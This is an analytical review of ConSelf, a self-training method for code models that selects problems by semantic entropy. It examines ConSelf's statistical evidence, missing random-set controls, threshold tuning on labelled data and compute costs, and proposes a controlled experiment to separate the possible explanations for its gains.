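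For one filter, their 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from ordinary training was −0.67 to +0.82 points. This implies the difference between matched runs had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With three runs, the interval would extend about 2.9 points either side of the average. If ConSelf's runs vary that much, no single comparison in the table is convincing. But ConSelf's filter helped in all six comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. That would be unlikely by chance, even though the comparisons share candidates and test problems, so the filter's effect in this setting is probably real.

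### Whether any smaller set would do

The filter also makes training much shorter. At 16 pairs per update, one pass over the filtered pairs gives DeepSeek-Coder about 400 updates, compared with about 2,900 for Self-DPO's pairs. If the labels are poor, fewer updates might do less harm, whichever problems they come from.

Zhang and colleagues tested their measure of uncertainty by using other signals to choose training sets of the same size as ConSelf's. They trained on all of these sets with the same weighted loss.

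| Training set | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All problems | 33.89 | 61.02 | 72.25 |
| Chosen by negative log-likelihood | 31.95 | 60.62 | 72.85 |
| Chosen by token-level entropy | 32.18 | 60.44 | 72.90 |
| Chosen by text-based semantic entropy | 33.65 | 61.75 | 72.20 |
| Chosen by code semantic entropy | 35.66 | 63.26 | 74.39 |

Code semantic entropy beat the next best signal by 1.5 to 2.0 points. On CodeLlama, the other three small sets did worse than the full set, so shrinking the data isn't enough to produce the gain.

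However, the comparison did not include a random set of the same size. A poor signal can lead to worse problems than random selection would, so beating one does not show that ConSelf's selection is better than chance. The closest substitute for a random set is the one selected by token-level entropy for DeepSeek-Coder, because that signal had almost no correlation with the pass rate. Training on that set gave a score 2.8 points lower than training on ConSelf's. But the set may still differ from a random one, because problems with low token-level entropy may be alike in other ways, such as having short or formulaic solutions.

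The set size also favours code semantic entropy, because Zhang and colleagues tuned it for that signal, through the threshold τ, and then used the same size for the other signals. Negative log-likelihood might have done better with a larger or smaller set.

He and colleagues measured the effect of size more directly with their random samples of DAPO. Training stayed stable on up to 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. Each run made 600 updates with 32 problems per update, enough for 600 passes through the smallest set and just over one through the largest. Across three random seeds, training never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512. A small enough set can therefore prevent collapse without selecting problems by difficulty.

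ConSelf's set isn't that small, since DeepSeek-Coder's 6,372 pairs, with at most three per problem, must come from at least 2,124 problems. ConSelf also trains on candidates sampled once, whereas He and colleagues' model kept producing new ones, so their threshold may not apply to ConSelf.

### The missing random third

SRT's experiment with the easiest third of DAPO also lacks this control. Shafayat and colleagues never trained on a random third, so we can't tell from this experiment alone whether training stayed stable because the problems were easy or because there were fewer of them.

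Other results suggest that easiness did matter. The easiest third of DAPO has about 5,800 problems, and He and colleagues found that training collapsed on random sets of both 2,048 and 8,192, although they used a smaller model. Shafayat and colleagues' model lasted for more than two passes through the 12,000 easier problems in MATH, or about 1,500 updates. Training was therefore stable for longer on a set twice as large, because three passes through the easiest third of DAPO take only about 1,090 updates.

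The 919 AIME questions are weaker evidence about the effect of dataset size than they seem. Ten passes through them take about 575 updates, and accuracy on the full DAPO set peaked after 400 to 600 updates, so the AIME run may have ended too soon to show a collapse.

Training on the easy third may also have been stable because the model soon stopped learning much from it. The self-assigned reward rose quickly and settled around 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why the model did not collapse, but acknowledge that it still might with more training. By this account, selection delays collapse mainly by weakening the training signal rather than by improving the labels. Accuracy did improve, so the signal was useful at first.

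They repeated the test on Qwen3-14B-Base, using the easy subset they had chosen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The larger model didn't collapse either, which suggests that a model may not need problems chosen using its own uncertainty.

### Gains without choosing problems

Self-training can improve code models without any filter. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sample solutions from a model using particular settings for temperature and truncation (excluding unlikely tokens), then fine-tune the model on those raw samples. Six models from three families made substantial gains on LiveCodeBench, even though the method doesn't run the programs, count votes or use a verifier.

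Self-SFT, which fine-tuned on the winning program for every problem, had the opposite effect and made all three of ConSelf's models worse. The sampling settings and the way the two teams tested their models may each explain part of the difference. ConSelf always takes the most likely next token at test time, while Zhang, Bai and colleagues sample then too. Training that mainly makes unlikely tokens rarer could improve sampled answers without changing the most likely answer. Either way, a fair test of selection should include an unfiltered baseline with well-chosen sampling settings.

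Verified training isolates the effect of choosing problems, because none of its labels come from a vote. One filter that Liang and colleagues tested keeps a problem only if more than 20 percent and fewer than 80 percent of its candidates are correct. With five candidates, that means two or three. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 42.01 to 49.77, and adding the filter raised it to 49.85. Concentrating on problems the model solves about half the time therefore made almost no difference, although the confidence interval includes gains of up to 0.8 points.

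If this holds more widely, selection probably helps self-training mainly by removing wrong labels. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) supports that explanation. In it, a code model trains repeatedly on those of its own programs that an automatic check has accepted. The gain on separate tasks rose at a roughly constant rate as the share of correct programs among those accepted went from 25 to 100 percent. A strict check with a sampling budget of eight beat a looser one with a budget of 32. ConSelf's filter also raises the share of good training pairs, but it relies on agreement instead of an outside check.

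### True answers in the tuning

ConSelf trains without expected outputs, but Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used them to choose its threshold, τ. They chose τ on the official test set of TACO, the collection they took their training problems from. They don't specify how they scored each threshold, but their main metric is the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, which requires true tests to compute.

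This set doesn't overlap with the final benchmarks, so the tuning didn't expose the answers to them. Choosing one of ten thresholds, for example, also supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model to program. The labels show how much a model's programs can disagree before training on the majority stops being useful.

In a field with no checked problems, researchers would have to guess the threshold or borrow one from another model. Training Qwen2.5-Coder with the other models' threshold of 0.3, instead of its own 0.55, would show how much a wrong threshold hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues report results across a full range of thresholds only for DeepSeek-Coder.

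Tuning the threshold may also have given ConSelf an advantage over the unfiltered methods, which had no threshold to tune. A fairer comparison would let every method use the same checked problems, for example to choose a learning rate or, as Shafayat and colleagues did, to decide when to stop training.

Measurements can also rely on true answers. He and colleagues propose judging how well a model would respond to verified training by counting the updates it goes through under majority voting before it collapses. This test uses true answers to detect collapse, although they describe it as requiring none. They define collapse as the point at which reward accuracy, which compares the model's rewards with the true ones, falls below 1 percent. A version without labels would need a different sign of collapse, such as a sudden jump in vote share.

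### What selection costs

ConSelf has to write and run 15 programs for each of its 19,764 problems (296,460 programs in total) before it can drop any, so the filter reduces computation only during training.

A rough calculation shows how much that is worth. Let writing one program cost one unit. Zhang and colleagues use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training on a program then costs about three units: one pass forward through the model, one backward, and one forward through the frozen copy. A preference pair contains two programs, so it costs six. For one pass through DeepSeek-Coder's data, the costs are:

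| Method | Writing programs | Training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-DPO | 296,000 | 280,000 | 577,000 |
| ConSelf | 296,000 | 38,000 | 335,000 |

The filter cuts training compute by 86 percent but total compute by only 42 percent. The percentage of time saved is probably even smaller, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses hardware less efficiently than training. These figures also exclude the compute needed to run the programs.

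Selection saved even less in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. They sampled 32 solutions to each of DAPO's 17,398 problems, about 557,000 in total, to find the easiest third. Three training passes through that third required another 557,000, so selection doubled the number of solutions the model had to write. Liang and colleagues point out a similar limit for filters that work during reinforcement learning. These filters act after the model has written its candidates, so they don't reduce the computation needed to write them.

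A signal that needs less computation could change this. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) selects problems using changes in the model's hidden states during a single attempt at each. If a similar method picked 3,000 of ConSelf's problems, the model would write 19,764 programs for the selection and 45,000 for the chosen problems, together less than a quarter of the present total. But Wu and colleagues designed their method for verified training, where the labels are right, so it might not find the problems on which the majority is right.

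### Larger models, more rounds and other tasks

The direct evidence for ConSelf comes from one team, three models of about 7 billion parameters, and one round of training on short programming problems. Four of the five scores in ConSelf's average come from two sets of problems, HumanEval and MBPP, because each set is used once with its original tests and once with stricter ones. There appears to be no published replication by another team and no test of the same filter on a larger model.

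*UCoder* (2025) tests larger models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but it selects among solutions, so it doesn't show what a filter on problems would add. The models train on programming problems they write themselves, and the method looks for correct solutions among groups of similar programs. *UCoder* reports results competitive with supervised training. It also reports that selection by consensus shows inverse scaling, which would mean that larger models benefit less.

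In verified training, the effect of filtering problems seems to vary with model size, but the evidence is limited. Liang and colleagues' filter, which keeps partly solved problems, lowered the average by 0.83 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it by 1.20 points on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both figures come from only three runs.

Repeated selection raises a further problem, because training changes the outputs the filter depends on. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied this with filters on programs instead of problems. In each round, the model writes a pool of programs, a filter selects 5,000, and fine-tuning on them produces the next model. The study compared no filter, fixed checks such as whether a program compiles, and the model's own scores. In every case, the model ended up worse than it started. Fixed checks kept programs executable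 and sometimes slowed the decline. When the model rated its own programs as acceptable or not, its ratings rose while the programs became less accurate.

Their explanation starts from the distribution of accepted programs:

q(c|x) = p(c|x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

Here p is the probability that the model writes program c for problem x, r is the probability that the filter accepts it, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the model comes to approve everything it writes, r is the same for every program and cancels out, so the accepted programs have the same distribution as the unfiltered ones.

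An entropy filter could weaken in a similar way, because training on majority answers tends to make a model's programs agree more. If the pool still contains one problem on which all 15 programs differ and another on which they all agree, a threshold of 0.3 stays at 0.81 nats. As entropy falls on other problems, more of them pass the filter. On some, the programs will eventually all agree and the problem will drop out, which may limit the damage. ConSelf runs only once, so its results can't show which effect would be stronger.

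Other systems select again as training continues. EMPO checks entropy throughout training, and ScPO filters its problems again before its second round. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes DiagEvo, which filters newly written questions by difficulty and by the ratio of votes between the two most common answers. That ratio would reveal an even split between two answers, which entropy can miss. But when a system changes its questions, labels and filter together, we can't tell how much the filter contributes.

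Evidence from other subjects also doesn't establish whether selecting problems produces the gains. Lee and Liang found gains in mathematics, science and code, but they filtered solutions with the model's own checks, which may have contributed to those gains. They acknowledge that their results also depend on how difficult and varied the starting questions are.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

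*CircuitLens* (2026) uses some of the missing controls in verified training. It ranks DAPO problems by a score computed from 46 of a model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. It then trains on the top, middle and bottom tenths (1,718 problems each) and on random tenths, using five seeds. It also repeats the scoring with randomly chosen heads to check whether the choice of heads matters.

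A similar test of ConSelf could start from one model and one pool of 296,460 programs, then train on equal numbers of pairs with the same loss:

| Problems | How the pairs are labelled | What the set tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConSelf's selection | Majority behaviour | The method itself |
| Random | Majority behaviour | Smaller size and fewer updates |
| Random, with the same share of good pairs as ConSelf's | Majority behaviour | Better labels |
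| ConSelf's selection | True outputs | Choice of problems with correct labels |
| Random | True outputs | Baseline for the set above |

If the first two sets gave equal scores, the only benefit of ConSelf's filter would be a smaller training set. If the first set scored higher than the second but no higher than the third, better labels would explain the gain. If ConSelf's selection still beat random problems when both had true outputs, the choice of problems would matter apart from label quality.

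Researchers would need to fix the threshold in advance, perhaps by taking it from a different model, and use more than three runs. With the variation that Liang and colleagues found, 12 matched runs would give an interval of about ±0.75 points, enough to detect a two-point effect but not a half-point one. Repeating the test over several rounds and on a much larger model would show whether the answer holds beyond the setting where ConSelf has worked so far.
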